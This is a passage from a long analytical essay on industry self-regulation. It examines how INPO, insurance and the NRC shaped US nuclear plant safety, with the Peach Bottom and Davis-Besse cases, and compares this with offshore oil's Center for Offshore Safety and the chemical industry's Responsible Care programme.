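Rees calls the system "communitarian regulation". Before the accident, each utility had behaved as an "island unto itself". In his account, INPO gave the utilities a shared idea of what a responsible operator does, which he calls an industrial morality, and chief executives enforced it on one another. This goes further than Olson's theory, because the executives he describes also came to care what their peers thought of them.

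Wallace (2011), a former senior executive of the nuclear operator Constellation Energy, writes in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that some members challenged INPO during its first five years. Wallace adds that senior executives then reviewed INPO and gave it more authority.

### What each owner owes for another's accident

The law makes the utilities hostages of one another in a very direct way. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, the owner of a nuclear plant must buy private insurance against claims from the public, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, wherever the accident happened. Each owner's contribution is called a retrospective premium. Leaving aside a surcharge for legal costs, the formula is:

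premium per reactor = (total claims − private insurance) ÷ number of reactors, up to a cap

The NRC adjusts the cap for inflation every five years. An earlier adjustment raised it from $83.9 million to $95.8 million, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Increase in liability premiums for US nuclear plants*. Since 2023 the cap has been about $158 million per reactor per accident, and an owner has to pay at most about $24.7 million of that in any one year.

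Suppose 95 reactors are in the scheme and an accident causes $5 billion of claims. Private insurance pays the first $500 million. The other $4.5 billion is split equally among the reactors, at about $47 million each, so a company with ten reactors owes about $474 million even if its own plants are faultless.

If the claims came to $20 billion, an equal division would be about $205 million per reactor, which is above the $158 million cap. Each owner would pay the cap for each reactor, so the company with ten would owe $1.58 billion, spread over nearly seven years. Payments from all the owners, together with the private insurance, would raise about $15.5 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $4.5 billion.

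The Price-Anderson Act probably did more to keep large operators interested in INPO than to bring them together in the first place. If claims from an accident exhaust the private insurance, operators owe a retrospective premium for each reactor they own, so the largest operators have the most to gain from keeping everyone else's plants safe. Devanney argues that the utilities founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them realise that the act had turned them into one another's insurers. This is unlikely to have been the main reason, because the premium was capped at only $5 million per reactor in 1979, and a moratorium on new plants would have cost the utilities far more. The claims from Three Mile Island did not exhaust the private insurance, so nobody owed a premium, and no accident since has triggered one. Congress raised the cap to $63 million in 1988, when INPO was nearly nine years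 old.

### The utilities' own insurer

Three Mile Island's owners also had to buy electricity to replace the plant's lost output, a large cost that Price-Anderson did not cover. In response, the utilities created a policyholder-owned insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Its first policy would start paying six months after an accident, at $2 million a week for a year and $1 million a week for a second year, for a total of about $156 million. The estimated premium was $1.7 million per reactor per year, more than seventeen times what the small utility in the table above paid INPO.

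Policyholders could also face an extra charge if another member had an accident. An executive at the March 1980 meeting said this was why he wanted to be sure that his "colleagues are just as good as I am". Selby had said a few months earlier that he expected the insurer to require participation in INPO, which would have given INPO the power of exclusion.

Lawyers advised against making membership a condition from the start because they feared it might break antitrust law. This surprised the commissioners, who had understood INPO's inspections to be a test of eligibility. Lee said he was not concerned about the exact size of the penalty. A poor evaluation would also make it harder for a utility to borrow.

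The link later became tighter. By 1984 NEIL was asking utilities, as a condition of insurance, to have INPO send it a copy of each evaluation. In 2010, NEIL's staff read the ratings at INPO's offices and took no copies. Sites with good ratings paid lower premiums. A utility that left INPO had to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would obtain equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left, and *Changing Business as Usual* reports that NEIL's board would soon have discussed withdrawing cover from one that did.

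NEIL could therefore make a bad rating expensive and threaten a utility that considered leaving. It is less clear that NEIL could make a stubborn management run its plant better, particularly if the utility's customers might end up paying the premiums.

### The regulator in the background

Only the NRC could order a reactor shut down. Lee hoped the agency would one day accept INPO's judgement on training and management, much as it already accepted the engineering profession's code for boilers and pressure vessels. The NRC's chairman, John Ahearne, replied that the agency had to carry out its own legal duties unless Congress changed the law or the commissioners formally found that something else met the requirements. Another commissioner, Peter Bradford, warned that self-regulating industry groups sometimes end up protecting their worst members.

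INPO was to keep the NRC informed about the industry as a whole, but its findings on a particular plant belonged to the utility. By 2010 it also notified the agency if it found serious problems at a specific plant. Utilities might stop talking openly to INPO's inspectors if they thought everything would reach the government, but they had less reason to listen to the inspectors if they were sure nothing would.

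### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant tested this system. The main record is a confidential letter that Zack Pate, INPO's president after Wilkinson, wrote to a committee of the utility's board on 11 January 1988. The utility's president, Austin, forwarded it to the NRC with INPO's earlier findings attached (Austin 1988). Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had done its job, but the attached findings were written at the time of the events, and Austin did not dispute that INPO had given the warnings.

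In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining. They told the chief executive that managers and supervisors were unwilling to correct their staff, and that many of the problems were old ones. INPO sent the next team earlier than usual, in December 1985. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a 5. The utility's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO wrote to the chief executive again about their behavior.

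Pate went to Philadelphia in April 1986 to meet privately with the chief executive and Austin. Operators had recently mishandled the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. INPO's system for sharing lessons had failed at its last step, because the utility had not trained the operators on similar mistakes at other plants.

The NRC was no more successful at first. In June 1986 it criticised the same weaknesses in management and imposed a $200,000 penalty over operators' errors. Its chairman met the utility's chief executive in November. The utility drew up improvement plans and reorganised. INPO saw some progress that autumn and raised the rating to 4.

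Late in 1986 the utility hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to the utility's management, and when that made no difference they went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On 31 March 1987, after its investigators had confirmed some of the information, the NRC ordered the utility to shut down both reactors. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) describes these events. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) attributes the shutdown to inattentive operators and to managers who had failed to identify and correct the problem.

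Witnesses told the utility's own investigation that almost every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some time in the preceding months. They described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, and reports that INPO's inspectors had found people sleeping. Pate's chronology supports neither claim. It first mentions sleeping in connection with the NRC's order, which it attributes to reports of operators asleep on shift. INPO's teams had correctly diagnosed slack management, but they visited for a couple of weeks a year and were poorly placed to see how operators behaved at night, unlike the General Electric engineers, who were there on every shift.

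### How the pressure finally worked

The company's executives did not immediately change their minds after the plant closed. At the chief executive's request, INPO set up a panel of five people from the industry to advise on recovery. The company then sent the NRC a plan in August 1987 without properly consulting the panel. Both INPO and the panel told the company that its head office was responsible for the trouble, but the executives continued to blame the plant. In September the executives repeated this view to the NRC's commissioners, who did not accept it.

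INPO inspected again that month and returned the plant to a rating of 5. When its team presented the results of a visit to head office in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised. In December the company let INPO see its interviews with staff about sleeping on shift only after Pate insisted.

By then he was already dealing with the board of directors, whose committee he had briefed in August. In his January letter he told the directors that what had happened was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He wrote that nobody at head office had been held to account, and that moving the same managers into new positions would not help. INPO normally kept its findings confidential, but he asked the chief executive to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and senior officials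 at the NRC, all of whom could hurt the company.

Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January. He commented that it raised "no new substantive issues" but accepted that management's response had been inadequate. He resigned on 3 February, and other senior executives also lost their jobs. The plant did not restart until 1989.

INPO had warned the utility privately for 27 months before the shutdown, and for the last 15 of those months the utility knew its plant had received the lowest possible rating. It tolerated its peers' disapproval while the reactors were running. NEIL had been entitled to see the evaluations since late 1984, but Pate's chronology mentions no action by the insurer before the NRC closed the plant. The NRC's own letters and penalty had not been enough either, so public authority made a difference only when the agency used its strongest power.

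The shutdown also cost the company money every day, and state officials were objecting to its plan to charge customers for replacement electricity (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, 1987). With the plant closed and the NRC unconvinced by the recovery plan, the directors had good reason to listen to Pate. He directed their attention to the senior managers, when the company preferred to discipline the operators. He probably sped up the executives' departures, but they might have left without him, because the NRC had also rejected the company's explanation.

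*Changing Business as Usual* describes Peach Bottom as the case that established INPO's clout within the industry, because executives at other utilities had now seen its criticism end careers. They had also seen that this happened only at a plant the government had already closed.

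## What INPO achieved and where it failed, 1989 to 2026

American nuclear plants have run far better since INPO's founding than before it. In 1980 their capacity factor, the share of their maximum possible output that they actually generated, was about 56 percent. It rose to about 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, and has mostly stayed above 90 percent since.

Other measures improved too. A typical reactor in 1980 had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's running. By the early 1990s it had fewer than two, and by 2000 it typically went a whole year without one. Workers' combined radiation dose fell from about 790 person-rem per reactor in 1980 to 330 in 1990 and 120 in 2000. "Significant events", the NRC's term for the more serious incidents, fell from nearly one a year per reactor in the late 1980s to fewer than one a year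 for every ten reactors around 2000.

The industry gives INPO much of the credit. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's president, Jim Ellis, and its chairman emeritus, Zack Pate, appeared in August 2010 before the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Senior industry figures told the commission that self-regulation had transformed the safety and performance of nuclear plants.

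Some of these figures are better evidence of safety than others. Unplanned shutdowns put stress on equipment and often follow a fault or a mistake, so having fewer of them is a good sign. The capacity factor measures only output. A plant that postpones an inspection to restart sooner will have a higher capacity factor, at least until equipment fails.

### Other explanations for the improvement

The NRC also became much stricter after Three Mile Island. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that the agency hired 146 inspectors and that new federal standards made evacuation plans mandatory and penalties harsher. These changes reached the same plants at about the same time as INPO's first inspections, so the dates alone cannot separate their effects from INPO's.

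The 1990s offer a slightly better test. According to The Nation, Republicans in Congress threatened the NRC's budget after 1994, and the agency's fines and citations had dropped markedly by the end of the decade. The plants kept improving, so fear of fines probably does not fully explain the improvement. However, the NRC may also have issued fewer fines because plants were breaking fewer rules.

Some improvement would probably have happened without INPO. More than 40 reactors started up during the 1980s, and new plants tend to have faults that their operators find and fix in the first few years. Several troubled reactors closed for good in the 1990s, which raised the industry's averages without making any remaining plant safer.

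Ownership also became more concentrated. In 1980, 64 utilities were eligible to join INPO, including those still building their plants. By 2010, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors run by 26 utilities, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. A company with a dozen reactors can move experienced managers to a weak plant and apply what it learns at one site to the others, with or without INPO's help.

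Finally, many states deregulated their electricity markets. Regulated utilities had earned a return on their investment that depended little on how efficiently they ran their reactors. From the late 1990s, 48 of the country's 103 reactors passed to independent companies that sold power at market prices and lost revenue whenever a reactor stopped. But deregulation cannot explain most of the improvement, because much of it came before the sales. Half of the sales took place in 2001 or later, by which time the capacity factor had risen by more than 30 percentage points. Managers may have started preparing for competition before their plants were sold, but that would hardly explain the fall in unplanned shutdowns during the 1980s.

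The ideal test of INPO's effect would compare its members' plants with similar plants outside it, but every U.S. operator has belonged to INPO since its early days. Foreign plants are a poor substitute because they face different regulators, and many have received similar inspections since the early 1990s from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident.

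### What happened when reactors were sold

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman studied how ownership affects safety by comparing reactors that utilities had sold to independent companies with reactors that stayed under price regulation. Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money, while others expected them to manage the plants better.

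Her method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the unsold reactors from the change at the sold ones:

effect of the sale = (sold, after − sold, before) − (unsold, after − unsold, before)

Suppose that unsafe events fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.6 at the unsold ones. The declines are 0.5 and 0.3, so the estimated effect of the sale is a reduction of 0.2 events a year. This estimate assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sale.

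Hausman found that safety improved and plants generated more electricity after the sales. The unsafe events she counted included fires, serious NRC enforcement actions and "initiating events", which are unplanned emergency shutdowns. According to a summary of the study (LSE, 2014), the estimates are noisy because such events are rare, but they held up under several methods of analysis.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of earlier studies of initiating events, and found a much smaller effect. It was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. Their result makes the case for a large benefit from the sales look weak, though it does not settle what happened to fires or enforcement actions.

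Hausman's study cannot show how much INPO achieved, because its method subtracts any improvement common to sold and unsold reactors. INPO inspected both groups, so any benefit it brought to both is included in the 0.3 of the example, along with the effects of shared NRC rules and better equipment. The study does suggest that private owners seeking a profit did not make reactors less safe, at least while both INPO and the NRC were watching them.

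INPO probably contributed to the improvement, though nobody can reliably measure how much. It worked directly on training, maintenance and the sharing of lessons, and the Peach Bottom affair had given executives reason to listen.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, when it tipped to one side. They found a cavity in the lid next to it. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked from a crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel over an area of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the reactor's pressure, and it was not designed to do so. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water.

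GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called the problem at Davis-Besse the most serious safety issue at a commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse had received warnings from elsewhere and failed to act on them, whereas in 1977 a warning from Davis-Besse had not reached Three Mile Island.

A French plant had found a cracked nozzle in 1991. American plant owners studied the problem and concluded in 1993 that routine inspections would reveal any leak well before acid did serious damage to a reactor's lid. The NRC agreed. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) found that the accident was preventable and described what the plant's staff had seen in the preceding years:

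- Between November 1998 and May 1999 they had to clean boric acid off the air coolers around the reactor 17 times. They blamed a temporary change to some pipework, but after reversing it they had to clean the coolers another 11 times.
- From May 1999, filters in the radiation monitors clogged with reddish-brown dust. A laboratory identified it as rust and suggested that it came from a very small steam leak.
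- In April 2000 they found so much acid on the lid that it blocked their inspection camera. They washed the lid but left some of the deposits, and the cleaning equipment was taken away after a day. The lid then went back on the reactor on schedule.

In 1990 an engineer proposed larger openings, which would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. Managers cancelled the project, and after it was revived in 1994, they postponed it at least 11 times. The plant also cut its engineering staff from 218 to 123 between 1991 and 2001.

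The company's auditors praised the cleaning in 2000 after reading a report on it, without looking at the lid or the video. The NRC's senior inspector at the site knew about the acid but did not tell his supervisor. NRC managers considered Davis-Besse a "good performer" and paid more attention to other plants. In late 2001 the NRC prepared to order the reactor to close for an inspection by the end of December, but then let it run until mid-February.

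The NRC's performance indicators did not reveal the problem either. Under the system the agency introduced in 2000, a plant like Davis-Besse would get extra attention if unidentified leakage reached half a gallon a minute. Leakage at Davis-Besse was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute, so the plant stayed in the best category. Restarting on time with acid still on the lid would, if anything, have raised the plant's capacity factor.

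### What INPO had told the plant

INPO had evaluated Davis-Besse in January 1993, about three years before the corrosion is thought to have started. The executive summary of its report mentioned only strengths, but the body contained five findings, which became public when the consumer group Public Citizen compared INPO's evaluations of nuclear facilities with the NRC's. INPO criticised teamwork in simulated emergencies, the accuracy of radiation measurements and how the plant qualified its radiation workers. It also found that many technicians did not know about lessons from radiation overexposures elsewhere, and that the plant reported equipment failures to INPO's shared database late or not at all.

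These last two findings resemble what went wrong later, because both concern a plant that was poor at exchanging lessons with the rest of the industry. INPO had noticed the weakness but did not consider it important enough to include in the summary executives were most likely to read.

At its usual rate of about one visit every two years, INPO would have inspected Davis-Besse roughly three times while the acid was eating into the lid. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, so outsiders cannot readily check what its teams told the company. The NRC's task force says that some "third-party reviews" noted the plant's history of leaks and an earlier case of acid corrosion but did not connect them, though it does not name the reviewers in that passage. Either INPO's methods failed to detect the problem, or its warnings failed to get the company to fix it, as had happened for more than two years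 at Peach Bottom.

The case also weakens a common argument for having both INPO and the NRC, that one will catch what the other misses. If three checks each miss a fault one time in ten, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand, provided they are independent. At Davis-Besse they were not. The company's auditors and the NRC's inspectors relied on the same internal reports, and the industry and the NRC both believed that dry acid on a hot lid would do little harm.

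Later in 2002, INPO sent its members a report on the corrosion and asked them to examine their own safety culture. The NRC tightened its inspection requirements, and many plants replaced their reactor lids with ones that used alloys more resistant to cracking (NRC).

### Whether the NRC relied on INPO too much

Critics had complained for years that the NRC was leaving its work to the industry, and their clearest example was training. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or guidance on training plant workers. In 1985 the agency issued a policy statement that relied on INPO's accreditation programme. Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC had to set binding requirements. The NRC issued them in 1993, but plants could still meet them through INPO's programme.

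In December 1993 Public Citizen published a comparison of INPO and NRC assessments of 56 facilities, which found many disparities. Public Citizen said the NRC had failed to address three of INPO's five findings at Davis-Besse and had contradicted the other two. Ivan Selin, the NRC's chairman, replied in April 1994 that the two organisations substantially agreed about the plant. INPO's report described a single two-week visit in detail, while the NRC's summarised up to two years of inspections. Some of INPO's findings concerned its standards of excellence rather than safety.

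That is a reasonable defence of the differences, but the NRC's review also found that the supervisor responsible for Davis-Besse had not read INPO's evaluations, although the agency required supervisors to do so when they visited plants. The NRC found similar lapses at other sites. NRC policy was for inspectors not to follow up INPO's findings normally, unless they raised a significant safety issue. This left each plant free to speak openly to INPO, but the NRC had to trust the plant to deal with most of what INPO found.

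The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) made a broader attack. It counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had not made, and found that the NRC had closed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring any change. Some of the closed issues may have needed no new rule once the NRC had studied them, so the count alone does not prove neglect. The report also quoted an NRC official who had complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". But it mainly criticized the NRC's reliance on individual operators, which would have been a problem even if INPO had never existed.

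Ellis and Pate could cite the plants' improved results. INPO could also demand things that would be hard to write into law, such as good teamwork or a chief executive who takes an interest. This is a reason to have INPO in addition to a strong regulator, but not a reason for the regulator to do less.

### The secrecy bargain

In 1984 Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project also asked the NRC to release some of INPO's reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to see federal records unless an exemption applies. The reports covered incidents and their lessons, not evaluations of particular plants. INPO shared them with the NRC on condition that the agency keep them confidential. The NRC refused the request, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information.

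The lawsuit lasted eight years, and its central question was what "confidential" meant. A 1974 precedent required the NRC to show that disclosure would probably make it harder for the government to get such information or would seriously harm the supplier's competitive position. In 1987 a panel of judges pointed out that the NRC could order the utilities to hand over the reports. The NRC replied that it would get worse reports that way, because INPO's analysts depended on frank comments from plant workers.

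In 1991 the judges asked for evidence on this point, including testimony from ordinary employees about whether confidentiality affected what they told INPO. The full court then took over the case and decided it without that evidence. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit voted seven to four to create a simpler rule. The government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The majority thought it "a matter of common sense" that firms would stop volunteering information if the government published it.

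Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, objected in her dissent that a company could now make a whole category of information confidential just by keeping it secret for long enough, and that judges could no longer ask whether the secrecy was reasonable. Public Citizen also alleged that the NRC had planned to make utilities report much more about equipment failures, but dropped the idea when INPO offered to run a voluntary system. An agency and an industry could therefore keep information from the public by agreeing to keep reporting voluntary. The majority answered that the act did not oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that would disclose the most.

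In 2019 the Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, dropping the requirement to show serious competitive harm, even for information that a company had to provide.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for what workers say in interviews. Operators may not admit mistakes if they fear being blamed, and INPO can't learn from mistakes it doesn't hear about. The argument is weaker for a plant's overall rating, which identifies no individual. If ratings were published, managers might argue harder over them, but neighbours and investors would know which plants INPO considered the worst.

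Secrecy also makes INPO itself hard to judge. Public Citizen's comparison led the NRC to discover that its supervisors were not reading INPO's reports, and this happened only because someone outside the industry had seen the reports.

### The copy in offshore oil

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and started an enormous oil spill. President Obama appointed a commission to investigate. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that summer that the commission might recommend a body like INPO for the oil industry, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal (2010)).

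In its final report in January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that government oversight would not be enough to make drilling safe and that the industry also had to police itself (Snow, *Spill panel*, 2011). It also wanted an independent agency to take over the government's own safety work (Safety+Health, *Blame to go around*). The commission argued that companies had to transform their safety culture to earn access to oil on federal property. It insisted that the industry's new safety body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, because API also lobbied against regulation.

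The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but made it part of API. The center's members must have outside auditors check their safety management systems, and the center accredits the firms that do the audits. It also collects incident data and shares lessons. Federal rules adopted in 2013 made such audits compulsory for all offshore operators, including nonmembers.

This arrangement is weaker than INPO's. The center has no permanent inspectors like INPO's, and the companies hire their own auditors. It does not rank members in front of one another's chief executives. No member-owned insurer bases premiums on its findings, and a company can keep drilling without joining.

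API's involvement is part of the reason, since a trade association has little to gain from embarrassing the companies that pay its dues. But a fully independent body would also have faced difficulties. In 1979 most nuclear utilities were local monopolies, so they could share what they knew without helping a competitor, whereas oil companies compete for drilling rights and guard their technology. A well may also involve an oil company, a rig owner and several contractors, who can blame one another, while a nuclear plant has one operator.

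Oil companies also had less reason than nuclear utilities to fear one another's accidents. The government suspended deepwater drilling in May 2010 but lifted the ban in October, and the largest companies could move rigs and money to other countries in the meantime, while a utility could not move a reactor. Other oil companies did not have to help pay BP's bill, as nuclear operators must if an accident exhausts the owner's insurance.

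### INPO in 2025 and 2026

INPO now depends on fewer and larger companies than it did in 1980. Constellation Energy operates 21 of the country's roughly 95 reactors. If INPO still charges by the reactor, as it did in 2010, Constellation's plants provide more than a fifth of its dues. No utility came close to that share under the original formula. Constellation has more reason than anyone to want other companies' plants run well, but INPO would also find it harder to offend Constellation than to offend any single member in 1980.

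The federal regulation behind INPO is changing as well. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and make its oversight of existing plants less burdensome. Another order set up a programme for the Department of Energy to approve test reactors without an NRC licence.

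The NRC can work faster without becoming weaker, and much of the delay in licensing had little to do with how plants run. But INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom led to changes in the company's management only after the NRC had shut the plant. If operators think the NRC is unlikely to shut another plant, INPO will have to rely more on peer pressure and the insurer.

INPO may have less influence over new developers. Many are young companies that have never run a reactor, and their executives have not spent years answering to the same group of peers. Some plan reactors of less than 100 megawatts, which are too small to be part of the Price-Anderson scheme for sharing the cost of accidents. A company that owned only such reactors would owe nothing after another operator's accident. But an accident at a small new reactor could still turn the public and Congress against the large old ones. The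 established operators therefore have good reason to bring the newcomers into INPO, even if they have to pay most of the cost themselves.

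## Responsible Care as a code without penalties, 1985 to 2002

Responsible Care's standards for chemical companies went beyond what the law required. But for most of the period up to 2002 its American members graded their own progress, and their trade association never expelled any of them for doing badly. The programme had no permanent inspectors like INPO's and no insurer that charged more for a poor rating.

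### From Canada to the United States

In the early 1980s Dow Chemical's Canadian subsidiary surveyed people living at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, but those further away judged it by the chemical industry as a whole, so its own good record hardly helped it. According to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), Dow and several other producers concluded that they had to act together.

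The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, but only a dozen members agreed to sign it in 1983. When the association asked the rest, several balked because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might use the statement to decide whether the company had taken enough care.

In December 1984 poison gas escaped from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal. At least 3,000 people died and some 200,000 were injured, according to *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), a study of the programme in Australia and North America. The disaster, together with a poll showing wide distrust of the industry, led the Canadian association to make commitment to the statement a condition of membership and set up task forces to turn it into detailed codes. The association also hoped to head off regulation, because the federal government was reviewing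 its law on toxic substances.

The American public also had a low opinion of the chemical industry, and the share with a favourable view fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In September 1988 a committee on public perception, chaired by Paul Oreffice of Dow, proposed that the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) adopt the Canadian programme. The board agreed unanimously and gave the programme $250,000 and three staff for the rest of the financial year, according to the minutes in the CMA's *Board of Directors Agenda* (1988). The association had taken in $15.7 million in the first two months of that year.

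The Chemical Manufacturers Association then voted to make participation compulsory for all members. Its *1990-1991 Directory* dates the vote to October 1988, while King and Lenox date it to October 1989 and treat 1990 as the programme's first year.

### What members promised

Each company signed ten guiding principles, including promises to respond to its neighbours' concerns, report hazards promptly and make safety and the environment a priority in planning new products. Six codes then set out more than 100 management practices. They covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, chemical process safety, distribution, employee health, and "product stewardship", which meant taking some responsibility for what suppliers and customers did with chemicals.

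The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no standard for the results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases, with no amount or deadline. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. The board had wanted this flexibility. At the meeting that approved Responsible Care, the chairman summed up the directors' view that they should avoid industry-wide numerical goals for cutting releases and let companies and plants set their own targets.

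Companies assessed themselves every year and sent the CMA a report signed by the chief executive. At first, only the consultant who added up the results for the whole membership knew how any one company was doing, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*. Executives also met in regional groups to compare progress and find out who needed help. A public advisory panel told the industry what outsiders were worried about but did not inspect companies. Canada's panel of twelve unpaid experts and environmental and labour advocates had a larger part in writing the rules, typically sending each draft code back six or seven times.

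The CMA's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme. It never expelled one, although Nash reports that some companies resigned under pressure to improve. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA held back partly because of antitrust law, but also because it depended on its members for dues and for influence in Washington, and because an expelled company would no longer have to listen to it.

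The Canadian association asked one member to leave for failing to carry out the public outreach requirements. In 1995 another member, Tioxide, received the largest penalty a court had imposed under Canada's federal environmental laws. The association's policy was to treat such a violation as a "red flag" rather than expel the company automatically.

### Who paid and who led

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) charged dues on chemical sales at a rate that fell as sales rose, and it capped each company's dues. It also collected a compulsory charge to publicise Responsible Care, which was 0.0131 percent of sales for 1992–93. The table applies the rates in the CMA's *Fee Schedule and Definition of Chemical Sales* (1995) to three hypothetical companies whose sales all count in full.

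| Company | Chemical sales | Dues | Outreach charge | Total per $1m of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $60m | $21,360 | $6,300 | $461 |
| Medium | $1bn | $291,000 | $105,000 | $396 |
| Large | $10bn | $781,100 | $281,900 | $106 |

Both charges reached their ceilings at sales of about $2.7 billion. The largest company therefore paid the most, but a much smaller share of its sales than the others. Its dues were about 3 percent of the total, so the CMA could have kept operating without any single member's dues. By custom, companies paying the maximum always had a seat on the board.

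The dues paid for lobbying and everything else the CMA did, so they are a poor measure of what companies spent on Responsible Care. Companies bore most of that cost directly, by training staff and changing how their plants worked. The outreach charge shows more clearly that outreach was a priority. It was meant to fund most of a $10 million programme in 1995–96, when members still did not have to let anyone check their reports.

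Large companies led because they had the most reputation to lose. King and Lenox found that larger firms, firms that made mostly chemicals and firms with well-known names were more likely to be members in 1990. They measured how well known a firm was by asking groups of business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Gunningham adds that a multinational could not easily hide its connection with a chemical accident. The head of Du Pont in Australia told an industry conference that on safety "we are only as strong as our weakest link".

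Small companies had less reason to care because few people knew their names, and they had less money for improvements that might take years to pay off. Large Canadian companies partly addressed this problem by teaching smaller ones how to control emissions, despite some unease about helping competitors.

### How King and Lenox measured pollution

King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because, since 1987, American factories that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The resulting database, the Toxic Release Inventory, covered more than 95 percent of the chemical industry's production. King and Lenox used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these, 130 firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and participants owned about a third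 of the plants.

Adding up pounds of chemicals would have been misleading, because some are far more poisonous than others. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals using the EPA's "reportable quantity", the size of accidental spill that requires emergency action:

weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity) for each chemical

The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 50,000 pounds of the alcohol would therefore score 10 for each, or 20 in total.

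A big plant usually pollutes more than a small one, and a fibre factory more than one that bottles industrial gases. For each narrow branch of the industry in each year, King and Lenox estimated how emissions rose with the number of employees. They then compared each plant's emissions with what a plant of its size and type would be expected to release:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

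They expressed the result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely plants of the same type differ. A firm's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more. A company with a dirty product therefore scored badly only if its production was dirtier than that of others making the same product.

### Whether members improved faster

King and Lenox then estimated how much each firm's relative emissions fell each year, controlling for its size, its emissions at the start of the year, its branch of the industry, its focus on chemicals and how well known it was. The figures below show how much more members improved each year than non-members. A negative number means members improved less.

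| Comparison, 1990–1996 | Firms | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Members against non-members | −0.045 | −0.021 |
| Each firm or plant against itself over time | −0.070 (not significant) | −0.009 (not significant) |

In the first comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the gap was modest, since the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes was about 0.4, nearly nine times as large.

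The second comparison controls for lasting differences between firms that the data might have missed. But its estimate depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, because data on firms that were members throughout cannot be used to measure the effect of joining. King and Lenox concluded that they had only weak evidence that members did worse, but stronger evidence that membership had not made firms improve faster.

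King and Lenox also compared the years before and after 1990, this time using each firm's total weighted emissions and the difference-in-differences method that Hausman later applied to nuclear plants. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. For individual plants the figures were 13 and 6, so improvement at members' plants also sped up, but by less than at other plants. These gaps remained significant when they compared each firm or plant with itself.

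With only three years of data from before 1990, it is hard to check whether the two groups had been following the same trend. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully at the start, making them look dirtier than they were. And the factors King and Lenox measured did not explain most of the variation in firms' progress, partly because emissions tend to fall suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members were mostly improving, but they did no better than nonmembers.

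### Dirtier firms joining, or members easing off

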